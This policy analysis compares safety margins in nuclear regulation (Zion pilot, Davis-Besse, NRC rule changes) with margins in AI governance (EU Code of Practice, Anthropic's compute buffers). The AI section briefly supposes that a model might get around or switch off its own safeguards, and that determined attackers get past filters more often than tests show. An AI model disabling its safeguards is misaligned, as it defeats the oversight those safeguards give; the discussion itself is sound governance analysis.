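With uniform distributions, the cladding reaches at most 1,144 °C after the power increase and fails at no less than 1,152 °C, so giving up 40 °C of margin appears to add no risk. With heavy-tailed distributions, failure was already more than five times as likely before the power increase as with normal distributions, although the increase adds a similar failure frequency. The result also changes if the spread is underestimated. If the standard deviation of the load is 80 °C instead of 60 °C, the normal distribution gives a failure probability of 0.0085 before any power increase, higher than the probability after the increase in the original example.

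Analysts would struggle to tell which shape is right. If the true chance of failure is 0.0012, a thousand simulations would produce about one failure on average and would have about a 30 percent chance of producing none. More simulations reduce this sampling error but can't correct a wrong assumption about the inputs.

### The pilot study at Zion

The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Safety Margin Evaluation* (2011) is the final report of a larger test of the method. The agency first wanted to know how margins would change under a rule that the NRC had proposed for pipe breaks. According to Izquierdo Rocha and colleagues, whose organization took part, the task group thought that question unsuitable for a research project and pointed out that a new rule does not affect any margin until an owner uses it to change a plant. The group, with experts from ten countries, instead studied a hypothetical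 10 percent power increase at Zion, an American plant that had permanently shut down, so the results would not affect its license.

The group assumed that the owner would get the extra power by spreading power more evenly across the core, leaving the hottest part unchanged. Participants took accident sequences from Zion's existing PRA, dropped those with frequencies below 10⁻⁷ per year, and selected those most likely to be sensitive to the change. They divided these among themselves and calculated how often the cladding would exceed 1,204 °C.

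| Accident | Frequency of exceeding 1,204 °C at original power, per year | At 110 percent power | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium pipe break | 8.4 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.64 × 10⁻⁶ | 8.0 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Loss of outside power and feedwater | 2.81 × 10⁻⁶ | 3.29 × 10⁻⁶ | 4.8 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Loss of water that cools essential equipment | 1.34 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.46 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Large pipe break | 2.49 × 10⁻⁹ | 2.52 × 10⁻⁹ | 2.8 × 10⁻¹¹ |
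| Steam generator tube rupture | 9.3 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 9.3 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0 |
| Turbine trip | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Loss of main feedwater | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The group estimated that the increases for three other types of accident were far below 10⁻⁷.

Traditional analyses of cladding temperature concentrate on the large pipe break, which contributed almost nothing to the increase, so such an analysis would have missed most of the effect. The frequency for medium breaks nearly doubled. The sequences that contributed most involved uncertain delays, such as how long operators take to act or to restore a failed system. Fuel heats up faster at higher power, so a delay that was once harmless may no longer be.

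The sequences most sensitive to extra power were also not necessarily the ones that dominated the risk beforehand. If a sequence already damages the core almost every time, extra power can hardly make damage more likely. It can raise the likelihood more in sequences that the plant usually survives, but only narrowly, and an ordinary PRA counts these as successes and does not examine them in detail.

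Each increase in the table is below the NRC's 10⁻⁶ boundary, but the three largest add up to about 1.4 × 10⁻⁶, which is above it. The group declined to add the results because participants had used different computer models and treated uncertainty differently. The sum is therefore only a rough indication, but it illustrates why someone has to look at all the sequences together.

The study also left out a planned second limit, on how close the fuel comes to overheating in more common events, because the group had too little time and no suitable risk model. Izquierdo Rocha and colleagues write that this omission would be unacceptable in a real assessment, and that the 10⁻⁷ cutoff would be too high. Because Zion's PRA was poorly documented, participants usually had to assume that a safety system either worked at its minimum level or failed completely. They also did not separate uncertainty due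 to chance from uncertainty due to lack of knowledge. They expected much of the resulting error to cancel because they were estimating a change in risk.

The participants also encountered the problem with distribution tails. Uniform and triangular distributions for delays could wrongly give a zero probability of damage, because they exclude the long delays that would cause it. The participants often had little data for choosing the right distribution. They concluded that the method was technically feasible, but had not settled whether its benefits justified the effort.

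### Later applications and Idaho's method

Chen, Lee and Lin applied the method to a 5 percent power increase at the Maanshan plant in Taiwan, using a small pipe break as the test case. Idaho National Laboratory, a US government research center, developed a similar approach called Risk-Informed Safety Margin Characterization. Analysts give each uncertain input a probability distribution, and a computer draws many combinations of values and simulates the plant's response to each one. The share of simulations that exceed a limit is an estimate of p. Full simulations are slow, so analysts also need simpler models that approximate them.

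The Idaho National Laboratory's *Industry Application ECCS Cladding Acceptance Criteria* (2015) was a first step towards a tool for managing margins under the NRC's proposed new cladding criteria, which would have accounted for the effects of keeping fuel in the core longer. Idaho National Laboratory (2017) later worked with staff from the South Texas Project nuclear plant and Texas A&M University to build a generic reactor model and a set of programs called LOTUS for assessing margins under the same proposal. The Commission returned the draft rule in 2024, which left these tools without the regulation they were meant for, although plant owners could use the same techniques with other limits.

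A larger physical margin can make little difference to a risk figure. Idaho National Laboratory simulated accidents in which a plant loses all alternating-current power, and compared ordinary fuel cladding with two more durable designs, one made of an iron-chromium-aluminum alloy and one with a chromium coating. The new designs usually delayed core damage by only a few minutes, or by about twenty minutes if batteries lasted four hours. The longest delay was one hour, with the alloy and eight-hour batteries. The laboratory expected very little improvement in core damage frequency (CDF). Operators might still value an extra hour in an accident that nobody had modeled.

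Programs for dynamic PRA, the tools that the action plan's experts said they would need for wider use, now exist. They simulate how an accident develops over time instead of fixing the order of events in advance. Dang, Roewekamp and Bareith (2026), in *OECD/NEA Working Group on Risk Assessment (WGRISK)*, count at least eight methods or programs with published case studies. Obstacles remain, partly because owners and regulators do not know what criteria a review would apply, how long it would take or what it would cost. The working group has recommended a trial review of a real decision. Participants in a separate 2025 workshop concluded that experts still need consistent ways of treating uncertainty and using it in decisions.

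### Is a probability still a separate safeguard?

There is a good case for treating safety margins as a requirement independent of probabilistic risk targets. An ordinary probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) can miss a loss of margin in the sequences it counts as successes, and most of the increase found in the Zion study came from sequences that a traditional analysis of the largest pipe break would not have covered. Izquierdo Rocha and colleagues argue that neither PRA nor traditional analysis alone can answer what "enough safety margin" means in rules such as Regulatory Guide 1.174. Analysts can also apply the method to limits that a plant would reach long before core damage. The chance that load exceeds capacity in a given accident, before it is multiplied by the accident's frequency, depends on evidence about temperatures and materials, not on how rare the accident is.

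The first objection to the method is that this multiplication turns the margin into another risk figure, which can be low for a rare accident even when the margin is completely lost. The action plan's experts intended analysts to compare such results with existing risk guidelines, and described the method's outputs as risk indicators that take margins into account. A regulator who judged margins only by these indicators would apply one test, whereas Regulatory Guide 1.174 has two. In terms of the three senses of independence, the margin would no longer be independent in decision and would not be fully independent in evidence.

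The measured margin also leaves out the same things as the risk estimate. If analysts omit a source of heat, the load distribution is too low and p is too small. The physical distance below the limit might still be large enough to accommodate the extra heat, but an owner who relied on p might already have used it up. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency accepts that its method shows no change if the whole load distribution stays well below the limit before and after a modification, and it regards the margin as adequate in both cases. That is reasonable if the distribution is right, but the uniform distributions in the example also showed no change, and only because they excluded extreme values.

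A regulator could keep the safeguard separate by capping p for every accident, however rare. With a cap of 1 percent, the power increase in the example would pass if the distributions were normal (p = 0.0072) but fail if they had heavy tails (p = 0.0121). The decision would therefore depend on an assumption about the shape of the distributions that the regulator could hardly check.

A fixed limit is less sensitive to this problem. Suppose the owner only has to show a 95 percent chance that the load stays below a limit, as the IAEA suggests for realistic calculations. At the original power, the temperature to compare with the limit would be 1,094 °C if the load's distribution is uniform, 1,099 °C if it is normal and 1,082 °C if it is heavy-tailed. These temperatures differ by only 17 °C, whereas the estimated chance of failure ranged from zero to 1 in 150. The distance between the limit and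 the point of failure then has to cover the extreme cases, and the regulator has to set its size without a reliable probability.

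## Who judges whether a margin is sufficient

When there is no reliable probability from which to calculate how large a margin should be, someone has to judge whether a plant's margin is large enough. Under Regulatory Guide 1.174, the NRC's staff usually make that decision. The ACRS may advise them, and the five commissioners can settle a dispute. The staff had to make such a decision under pressure at Davis-Besse, a plant in Ohio. The NRC let the plant's owner postpone an inspection, which a few months later revealed that acid had eaten through the thick steel of the reactor vessel.

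### The decision to postpone an inspection

The top of the reactor vessel at Davis-Besse is a steel cap called the head, 18 feet across and 6 inches thick. Vertical tubes, or nozzles, pass through it and contain the mechanisms that move the control rods. The water inside the vessel is at more than 2,000 pounds per square inch and contains boric acid, which helps control the nuclear reaction. A crack along the length of a nozzle can let this water leak out. A crack around the nozzle is more dangerous, because if it grows far enough, the pressure can eject the nozzle and leave a hole in the head.

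In 2001, inspections at the Oconee plant in South Carolina found cracks around nozzles. That August, the NRC asked owners of similar plants to inspect their nozzles by 31 December or explain why they could safely wait. Davis-Besse's owner, FirstEnergy, wanted to wait until the end of March 2002, when it had already planned to shut the reactor down for refueling.

GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), an investigation by the office that audits federal agencies for Congress, describes the evidence of cracking that the staff already had. The other six reactors from the same manufacturer all had cracked and leaking nozzles, and three had cracks around a nozzle. A FirstEnergy manager agreed that Davis-Besse probably had cracks and leaks too. The plant's license allowed no leakage through this part of the cooling circuit, but the staff thought they needed direct proof of a leak to order a shutdown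 under that rule. Only an inspection could provide that proof, and the plant had to shut down to be inspected.

The staff instead drafted an order on the ground that the plant might be in a hazardous condition. They had no guidance for writing such an order, so they borrowed the five principles of Regulatory Guide 1.174, which the NRC had written for owners who want to change their licensing basis. They asked whether the plant would meet the principles if it ran past December without an inspection.

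Their answers changed over the next 15 months. GAO reports what the staff concluded in mid-September 2001. *Anatomy of a Flawed Decision*, a critical report dated July 2002, reproduces a slide from a staff briefing on 30 November 2001. The NRC's reply to a draft of the GAO report (2004) summarizes the formal evaluation that the staff sent to FirstEnergy in December 2002.

| Principle | Mid-September 2001 | 30 November 2001 | December 2002 |
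|---|---|---|---|
| Meets regulations | Met | Probably not met, if someone inspected the plant | Met, because earlier inspections had followed the engineering code |
| Defense in depth | Not met | One of three barriers probably degraded, but the plant has a large containment building | Met, because all three barriers were intact and reliable |
| Sufficient safety margins | Not met | Margins probably reduced | Met, because even the largest cracks found around nozzles at such reactors were far from causing a failure |
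| Small increase in risk | Not met, because the estimate was close to unacceptable and very uncertain | Increase in core damage frequency (CDF) of 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ to 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ per year | Met, because the increase was within the guidelines |
| Monitoring | Not met | Impossible before the inspection | Not relevant to such a short delay |

*Anatomy of a Flawed Decision* treats the November slide as an admission that the plant failed four of the five principles. This slightly overstates the case on the third principle, because a reduced margin can still be sufficient. But the slide does contradict the NRC's later statement that its staff had believed the plant met the regulations.

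At the end of November, the NRC told FirstEnergy that a shutdown order was with the commissioners and asked whether the company could do anything to make it unnecessary. The next day, FirstEnergy offered to shut down by 16 February, lower the reactor's operating temperature from 605 to 598 °F, and assign an operator to start emergency cooling in an accident. The NRC accepted within days.

These measures did little to improve the margin. According to a calculation in an internal NRC e-mail quoted in *Anatomy of a Flawed Decision*, the lower temperature would reduce a crack's growth by less than 2 degrees of the nozzle's circumference over two months. Some cracks at Oconee already extended about 165 degrees around the nozzle. One NRC official told GAO that the measures were "window dressing". The staff did think that an operator dedicated to emergency cooling would significantly reduce the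 risk, but they learned after the decision that this person would also have other duties.

Nobody obtained new information about the condition of Davis-Besse's nozzles between September and the decision. The staff's two conclusions about margins differed mainly in what the staff counted as evidence. In September they considered the margins inadequate because past inspections could not have shown whether the nozzles were sound. In the later evaluation, they considered the margins sufficient because no crack found at another plant was close to causing a failure. The earlier approach fits the guide better, because the guide calls for an owner to show that a margin exists. But the guide contains no instructions for cases where evidence is missing, and GAO found that it also did not explain what the NRC should do if a plant failed some of the principles.

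The staff did not record how they had reassessed the principles before accepting FirstEnergy's offer, and they provided their written evaluation a year later, after the cavity was discovered. Outsiders therefore could not tell whether the staff had judged the margins sufficient in 2001 or had only justified the decision afterwards. GAO said it could not determine whether the decision was reasonable.

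### Two readings of one risk estimate

The risk estimate did not settle the matter either. The staff estimated that a nozzle would come out and cause a medium-sized loss-of-coolant accident about once in 50 reactor-years. FirstEnergy estimated that the chance of core damage after such an accident was 2.7 × 10⁻³, or about 1 in 370. The increase in CDF was therefore

(2 × 10⁻²) × (2.7 × 10⁻³) = 5.4 × 10⁻⁵ per year

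GAO concluded that this result, 5.4 × 10⁻⁵, was too high under the guide, because the NRC does not normally consider a change that adds more than 10⁻⁵. The NRC replied that the figure was only an intermediate step. The plant would run for another seven weeks, so the staff multiplied the figure by that fraction of a year, about 0.13. The product is about 7 × 10⁻⁶, but the NRC reported about 5 × 10⁻⁶. The NRC will consider an increase of either size if the plant's total CDF is below 10⁻⁴.

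Both sides had a point. Seven weeks of exposure is less dangerous than a year, and a risk method should account for that. But the guide's limits are per reactor-year, and averaging a brief increase over a whole year can make a high risk look small. GAO also cited a separate NRC guideline for relaxing a plant's operating limits, under which a core damage probability above 5 × 10⁻⁷ would be unacceptable. The NRC answered that this guideline applied only to equipment temporarily out of service.

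Steven Long, a senior risk analyst at the NRC, disagreed with the decision and objected to how the staff had chosen the seven weeks. In *Clarification of the Extent of My Dissent with the Agency's Decision* (Long 2003), a memorandum to the commissioners, he argued that the risk from cracked nozzles had not been zero before 31 December. If the staff had applied the same calculation to the 150 days between their request for inspections and that date, it would not have justified waiting even until December. At 5.4 × 10⁻⁵ per year, those 150 days would add about 2.2 × 10⁻⁵, and the whole 197 days about 2.9 × 10⁻⁵. Both exceed 10⁻⁵, so the estimate was acceptable only if the staff began counting on 1 January.

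Long also worked out how much the risk test could permit. Suppose that two of the 69 reactors of this general type ejected a nozzle every year. The average increase in CDF across the group would be

2 × (2.7 × 10⁻³) / 69 ≈ 8 × 10⁻⁵ per year

That is below 10⁻⁴. Long inferred from the NRC's past practice that 10⁻⁴ was the lowest level at which the agency might consider the public inadequately protected. But the NRC's design criteria require the cooling circuit to have an "extremely low probability" of abnormal leakage or gross rupture. In the December 2002 evaluation, the staff wrote that FirstEnergy did not have to show strict conformance with that criterion. Long saw this as replacing an existing requirement with a weaker, risk-based one without giving the public a chance to comment.

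The third principle is supposed to prevent this kind of substitution, although not all the NRC officials who made the decision relied on the risk estimate. Some told GAO that they had accepted the February date largely because of it. One had ignored it, and another had wanted the plant to shut down in December because the data on cracks were too poor to show that a nozzle was unlikely to come out. GAO's consultants, three academic engineers, concluded that the NRC had no set method for weighing a risk figure against other evidence, so the figure's influence depended on who was making the decision.

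### The cavity in the vessel head

When the plant shut down in February 2002, FirstEnergy found three leaking nozzles, one of which had begun to crack around its circumference. Acid had eaten a cavity through the steel of the head beside one of the leaking nozzles. Only a stainless steel lining less than a third of an inch thick held back the water over an area of about 16.5 square inches. The lining's designers had not meant it to withstand the pressure alone, and it had bulged and showed signs of cracking.

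The staff knew that boric acid might leak onto the head, but they expected it to dry into harmless crystals, as it had at the six similar plants. Their estimate therefore contained no term for corrosion. GAO's consultants thought the staff should have anticipated corrosion, because French plants had reported it in the previous decade and laboratories had published tests. An internal NRC memorandum from 1994 had also concluded that leaking water could corrode the head, but it treated the problem as long-term because some analyses suggested that the corrosion would take at least six to nine years to threaten the head's strength. According to NRC's *Final Precursor Analysis* (2005), the nozzle beside the cavity had probably been leaking for six to eight years.

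The 2005 analysis estimated how dangerous the plant had been during the year before the discovery. Analysts did not know exactly how the cavity had grown, so they combined experts' judgments about its past size with calculations of how cracks and corrosion spread. They then estimated how likely the cooling circuit had been to break open.

| Size of break | Usual frequency per year | Estimate for Davis-Besse |
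|---|---|---|
| Small | 5 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.17 |
| Medium | 4 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.015 |
| Large | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.03 |

Together these give roughly a one-in-five chance of a loss-of-coolant accident that year. The NRC's 2005 figure for the resulting increase in the probability of core damage was 6 × 10⁻³. That figure also includes two faults unrelated to the nozzles: debris that could have clogged the intake for the emergency pumps, and a design flaw that made some of those pumps vulnerable to debris. For the damaged head alone, the increase was above 10⁻⁴, at least roughly twice the staff's original yearly estimate of 5.4 × 10⁻⁵.

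A factor-of-two error would be small for a risk estimate, and some people at the NRC used a similar comparison to defend the original calculation. Long replied that the two figures measured different things. The earlier assessment covered only 65 of the 69 nozzles, because FirstEnergy had argued that cracks could not eject the four near the center. The nozzle with a crack around it and the two beside cavities were among those four. The 2005 analysis supports Long's objection. It put the frequency of nozzle ejection at about 10⁻² per year, half the value the staff had used. The original estimate was therefore high for the failure it covered, and it omitted the corrosion.

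The staff's reasoning about margins had the same weakness. They were probably right that cracks around the nozzles were some way from causing a failure. The cracks at Oconee were about half the size needed to eject a nozzle, according to Long, and those at Davis-Besse turned out to be within the range the staff had predicted. But the staff were judging the margin in the strength of the nozzles, and the damage that had used up most of the plant's margin was in the head.

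Strict use of the third principle would have helped for a different reason. In September, the staff had considered the margins insufficient simply because nobody had inspected the nozzles properly. If they had kept to that view, an inspection in December would have revealed the cavity, although nobody was looking for one. The benefit would have been limited because, as the NRC points out, the plant would have had the same corrosion on 31 December. After a leak that had lasted for years, the earlier inspection would have avoided seven more weeks with a badly weakened head.

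### A disputed show of hands

The NRC's Inspector General, its internal investigator, criticized the decision in December 2002. *Report on NRC's Regulation of Davis-Besse* (Meserve, 2003), the commissioners' response, reproduces the five findings and answers each one. According to the Inspector General, the delay was "driven in large part by a desire to lessen the financial impact" on FirstEnergy. The Inspector General also found that the staff had informally set an unreasonable standard by requiring absolute proof of a safety problem before shutting a plant down. The findings added that the staff had chosen 31 December for practical rather than scientific reasons, so they could not explain why that date was safer than 1 January.

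The commissioners unanimously rejected four of the findings and accepted part of the fifth, agreeing that the staff should have documented their reasons sooner. Meserve, then the NRC's chairman, argued that cost had mattered only after the staff were satisfied about safety. According to the response, the relevant experts had unanimously agreed that running until 16 February raised no significant safety concern, and it was unfair to criticize a decision about cracks because of corrosion that nobody knew about. GAO later found nothing in the NRC's records to confirm or refute the claim about cost.

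The claim of unanimity is doubtful. Long, who was in the room, described two shows of hands. In the first, on whether to issue the order, three staff members voted in favor, and the managers, who substantially outnumbered the technical reviewers, were against. In the second, everyone agreed that Davis-Besse was unlikely to eject a nozzle before 16 February, but Long did not accept that this meant there was no significant safety concern. A plant can be unlikely to have an accident in the next seven weeks and still have too little margin, which is why Regulatory Guide 1.174 treats risk and margin as separate questions. The commissioners merged the two when they reported the second vote as agreement on safety in general.

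GAO recommended that the NRC write specific guidance on when to shut a plant down. The NRC refused, saying that its rules were sufficient in the vast majority of situations and that senior managers should decide unusual cases after consulting experts. It considered combining risk figures with other evidence a strength of its process. Long had spent 16 years promoting the use of risk assessment at the agency, but wanted the NRC to keep procedures that could work without it when risk information was poor.

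Davis-Besse is an imperfect test of the third principle because the staff were using a guide written for another purpose and relied on information from FirstEnergy that an NRC task force later found inconsistent with the plant's own records. It is still strong evidence that a requirement for "sufficient" margins may do little to restrain a decision if the people applying it can change what counts as sufficient and write down their reasons later.

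### Emergency pumps and containment pressure

A different dispute, which the Commission settled in 2011, shows that experts can disagree about a margin even when they have years to discuss it and nobody is hiding anything. It concerned the pumps that return spilled water to the core after a pipe break. This water is hot, and if the pressure at a pump's inlet falls too close to the pressure at which the water boils, bubbles form inside the pump, which then delivers less water and may be damaged.

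Engineers express the margin against boiling as a height of water:

available head = (P − Pᵥ) / (ρg) + h − losses

Here P is the pressure above the water, Pᵥ is the pressure at which the water would boil at its current temperature, ρ is the water's density, g is the acceleration due to gravity and h is the height of the water above the pump. The losses come from friction in the pipes and strainers. The pump works properly if the available head is at least the head it requires.

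Suppose a pump requires 7 meters of head, the water is 5 meters above it, and friction takes away 1 meter. At atmospheric pressure, water at 80 °C gives an available head of about 9.7 meters, which is more than enough. If the owner then raises the reactor's power, the fuel gives off more heat after an accident and the water reaches 95 °C. The available head falls to about 5.8 meters, so by this calculation the pump no longer works.

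Steam from the broken pipe raises the pressure inside the containment building, and in this example an extra 0.12 atmospheres would restore the missing head. An owner who includes this pressure in the calculation can raise the power without replacing the pumps. In 1970, federal guidance advised against relying on this pressure, but the NRC later allowed some plants to do so. Power increases then led more owners to ask for permission.

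The objection concerns defense in depth. Normally the pumps protect the core, and the containment building limits the release of radioactive material if the pumps fail. If the pumps need the containment to hold pressure, a leak in the building could disable them, so one fault would weaken two layers of protection. A risk assessment is likely to show that this adds little risk, because a pipe break and a large containment leak would rarely happen together.

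The staff would let owners count on the pressure if they allowed for uncertainty in the calculation and gave good reasons to expect the building not to leak. The ACRS thought owners should rely on the pressure only to a limited extent, and only after showing that they had no practical way to avoid it, such as changing the equipment. In March 2011 the Commission adopted the staff's approach and asked them to clarify the guidance on defense in depth.

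The two groups agreed about most of the physics but disagreed about whether an owner who could afford better pumps should have to buy them when the calculated benefit was tiny. More data on pumps would not have settled this, because the question is how much independence between layers is worth paying for. The Commission had the authority to decide and did so openly, which is better than the undocumented decision at Davis-Besse. But its decision also shows that what counts as "sufficient" protection can depend on which group of experts has the final say.

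### Owners as judges of their own changes

In both cases, NRC employees or advisers considered the margin before the NRC made its decision. The rule proposed in July 2026 would change that for some modifications. It follows President Trump's Executive Order 14300 of 23 May 2025, which calls for a "wholesale revision" of the NRC's regulations. The NRC says the proposal draws on decades of experience, but acknowledges that some of the changes had not been priorities before the order. It expects the rule to save the agency and industry a net $1.86 billion, before discounting.

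Owners can already make some changes without approval if the changes cause no more than a minimal increase in accident frequency or the likelihood of equipment malfunction. The proposal would let them use risk figures to show this, within the limits described earlier.

Those limits are strict enough that the delay at Davis-Besse would have exceeded the CDF limit of 5 × 10⁻⁷ about tenfold, even by the NRC's favorable method of averaging. But an owner's risk figure depends on the quality of its assessment, and FirstEnergy's assessment had left out the nozzles that mattered. The NRC defended itself in 2004 by saying that it must rely heavily on owners for complete and accurate information. Under the proposal, the owner would supply the information, calculate the risk, judge the margin and approve the change.

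In its letter of 24 July 2026, the ACRS supports the proposal "at a high level". It considers risk assessments much more mature than when the NRC first let owners approve changes, and thinks decades of peer review have reduced concerns about their quality. But it complains that owners would get little guidance on judging margins. The precision of the risk limits makes this gap more serious. An owner and an inspector can easily agree that 4 × 10⁻⁷ is less than 5 × 10⁻⁷, but they have no such test for a margin, so they will probably give most of their attention to the risk limits.

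The committee wants the staff to use what they learn from early audits to improve the guidance. This would help later owners more than the first ones, since an audit comes after the owner has approved the change. It would also work only if inspectors recognized a bad justification. At Davis-Besse, inspectors had seen boric acid on the reactor vessel head and in air filters without realizing its importance, and the NRC had rated FirstEnergy a good performer throughout.

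The proposal could also affect how large a margin appears to be. Owners now need NRC approval for many changes to their calculation methods. Under the proposal, an owner could make some of these changes without that approval if the NRC had approved the owner's program for testing models and estimating their uncertainty. The ACRS describes this as a shift from approving individual models to approving the process owners use to establish that low- or medium-risk models are credible. An owner could therefore approve a new method that increases the calculated margin, then approve a plant change that uses up the increase. The models that matter most would presumably still need individual review.

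Owners who wanted to replace an acceptance criterion altogether would still need the NRC's agreement. NRC's *Executive Order 14300* (2026), a set of slides from a public meeting in August, compares this option with the existing exemptions. To get an exemption, an owner must show special circumstances but only has to demonstrate that there is no undue risk. Under the new option, the owner would not have to show special circumstances but would have to demonstrate the same level of safety as the original criterion provides. That requirement is a safeguard if reviewers can tell whether two different criteria are equally safe. Under the draft guidance, a panel of experts would evaluate margins, and owners should consider the cumulative effect of several alternative criteria.

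### Which events need a margin at all

The draft guidance would also settle some questions numerically before anyone judged a margin. Under the cut-offs described earlier, the estimated frequency of whatever starts an event would determine how strictly owners have to analyze it, and usually whether they have to analyze it at all.

For events in the middle group, with frequencies from 10⁻⁶ up to 10⁻⁴, the owner would have to address "cliff-edge effects", in which a slightly worse event has much worse consequences. For example, a flood that rises one centimeter above a wall may disable everything behind it. This is a sensible use of margins, because the owner would have to consider how close a plant is to sudden failure and not only how often a flood will happen. But there is no such check for events below 10⁻⁶, which could be just as close to a cliff edge.

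The frequencies also describe a typical plant, while a margin may be most valuable at an unusual one. The NRC's usual frequency for a large break was 5 × 10⁻⁶ per year, which would belong in the middle group. The estimate for Davis-Besse in the year before the cavity was found was 0.03, about 6,000 times higher. If an owner had relied on the usual figure to relax the analysis of large breaks, the plant would have had less protection against an accident that was far more likely there than elsewhere.

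The draft partly protects against this mistake. Owners would use the upper end of the uncertainty range, which might move a large break into the stricter group, and the emergency cooling rules separately require an analysis of pipe breaks. But an uncertainty range based on ordinary plants would not extend to 0.03. The proposal would also remove a requirement to evaluate accidents in which a control rod is ejected or falls out of the core, and let applicants propose a different accident for testing the systems that control the reaction. This could make sense for a reactor of a very different design, but someone would have to judge whether the replacement accident was demanding enough.

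The ACRS considers the cut-offs workable and welcomes their "analytical discipline". It suggests adding limits on consequences within each group, because risk depends on an event's consequences as well as its frequency. It also warns that the cut-offs could cause confusion. Another NRC-endorsed method for new reactors uses different cut-offs and sorts whole accident sequences by frequency, not just the events that start them. The same accident could therefore fall into different groups under the two methods and face different requirements for showing a margin.

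The committee worries that such a broad rule, written so quickly, may contain contradictions, and that removing detailed requirements could create new weaknesses. It asked the staff to look for both problems during the public comment period. But the executive order that led to the proposal also directs the NRC to cut the committee's personnel and functions to the legal minimum and to limit its licensing reviews to issues that are truly novel or noteworthy. If the NRC follows that instruction closely, routine power increases and similar changes will get less independent scrutiny while owners gain more freedom to judge their own margins.

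The public comment period ended on 31 August 2026. At its August meeting, the NRC estimated that it would publish the final rule in December.

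## What AI rules and company frameworks say about margins

People who disagree about a margin at a nuclear plant at least have a limit to measure it from, such as 2,200 °F. Companies that develop the most advanced AI models mostly write their own limits, usually as capability thresholds. A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability in a model at which stronger safeguards become mandatory. For example, a company might set one at the ability to help people with basic scientific training make a biological weapon. A margin could then be the distance the company keeps between its models and the threshold, or extra strength in the safeguards.

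### The European Code of Practice

The European Commission published its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice in July 2025 to help companies comply with the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI. The part that deals with margins covers "systemic" risks, the large-scale harms that the most advanced models might cause. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces this part. The experts who led the drafting assumed that it would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies.

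A company that signs the Code has to identify each model's systemic risks, estimate how likely and how severe the harm would be, and decide whether the risks are acceptable. For that decision, Measure 4.1 normally requires the company to define tiers of risk according to what a model can do. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must lie beyond the model's present abilities. The company then applies its criteria "incorporating a safety margin". The margin has to be "appropriate" and to allow for limitations, changes and uncertainties in three areas:

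- the sources of risk, for example because a model becomes more capable after the company has tested it;
- the assessment, for example because testers did not draw out everything the model can do, or because similar assessments have been wrong before;
- the safeguards, which people or the model itself might get around or switch off.

Taking past errors into account is a practical version of the correction that Ord and colleagues proposed for very low risk figures.

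Under Measure 4.2, the company may keep developing, selling or using the model only if it finds the risks acceptable. If it doesn't, or can foresee that it soon won't, it has to restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, add safeguards and repeat the assessment. Measure 7.2 requires the company to justify its decision in a report to the EU's AI Office, which must describe the margins and the conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. The AI Office may let a company deliver the full report up to 15 working days late, but this part is still due on time. Companies have to publish only summaries, "as necessary", so the public may learn much less.

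Measure 4.1 sets no minimum size for the margin and gives no method for calculating one. The Code also accepts risk estimates expressed as ratings, such as "moderate", instead of numbers. A company whose limit is "high" could call the step from "moderate" to "high" its margin, and nobody could tell how large that step is.

Measure 4.1 also does not explicitly require a company to keep the margin when the risk estimate is favorable. Under Regulatory Guide 1.174, the margin is a separate test, but in the Code it is part of a single decision about whether the risk is acceptable, and the company writes the criteria for that decision.

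Suppose a company will accept at most a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance that criminals use its model for a catastrophic cyberattack, and it estimates the chance at 1 in 50,000. It could report a fivefold margin. If its analysts then assumed that fewer criminals would try, and lowered the estimate to 1 in 200,000, the margin would become twentyfold even though the model and its safeguards hadn't changed. This kind of margin is the gap between the estimated risk and the risk target, so a lower estimate always enlarges it.

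The company could instead measure the margin by the model's ability. Suppose a model reaches a tier when it completes 60 percent of a set of hacking tasks, and the new model completes 42 percent. The testers add 6 points because better prompting might draw out more ability, and 8 points for improvements they expect before the next test. The adjusted score of 56 percent is still below the 60 percent limit, and it doesn't depend on an estimate of how many criminals would try to misuse the model.

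This scale does not cover weak safeguards. If a filter stops 99 of every 100 dangerous requests in tests but only 90 of every 100 from determined attackers, ten times as many get through. The company would need a separate margin for that difference.

The Code asks for a safety margin on each risk the company has identified and on the overall risk. It also requires open-ended testing for unexpected behavior, but if the company misses a type of harm, only the margin on overall risk can allow for it.

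CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, describes the Code as a voluntary tool that may influence what other countries expect. Companies can decline to sign it and show in other ways that they comply with the AI Act, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The Act binds them either way. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to request information, demand access to models and order recalls. It can also fine a provider up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...* (The Next Web, 2026). But Measure 4.1 sets no numerical margin, so officials who thought a margin was too small would have to argue that it was not "appropriate". METR, an organization that tests AI models, also calls for "appropriate safety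 margins" in its 2025 template for company frameworks that follow the Code.

### Buffers below a capability threshold

The first version of the safety policy of Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, included a numerical margin in September 2023. It was a sixfold buffer in effective compute, a measure that combines the computing power that goes into a model with improvements in algorithms. The company's tests were supposed to give warning when a model had about a sixth of the effective compute at which it might reach a threshold. This was a margin in the engineering sense, and a low estimate of the chance of harm would not have widened it.

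The time that such a buffer provides depends on how fast models improve. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) uses ninefold growth in effective compute per year as an example of ordinary progress, and 81-fold growth as an example of progress at twice that rate. If g is the yearly growth factor, a sixfold buffer lasts for

t = ln 6 / ln g

years. That is about ten months at ninefold growth and five months at 81-fold growth. Anthropic now publishes a full risk report every three to six months, so at the faster rate its models could use up the entire buffer between two reports. (It also publishes a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model.)

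Anthropic dropped the sixfold figure in October 2024, saying that the science of evaluations was not mature enough to predict the exact buffer needed. It had already failed to apply the rule fully, because its tests in one domain were not designed to establish the sixfold buffer and it had relied on observation and rough predictions instead (Anthropic, 2026). It considered the resulting risk minimal because abilities were improving fairly smoothly with scale.

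These are good reasons to doubt that six was the right number, but a company that cannot measure its distance from a threshold needs a larger margin. Anthropic first replaced the buffer with a requirement to show that its models were "sufficiently far" from the thresholds and to estimate informally how further development would affect the models. Version 3.4 of the policy, in force since July 2026, requires no buffer. It mentions only that adding earlier thresholds for automated research, with less demanding safeguards, "may be sensible".

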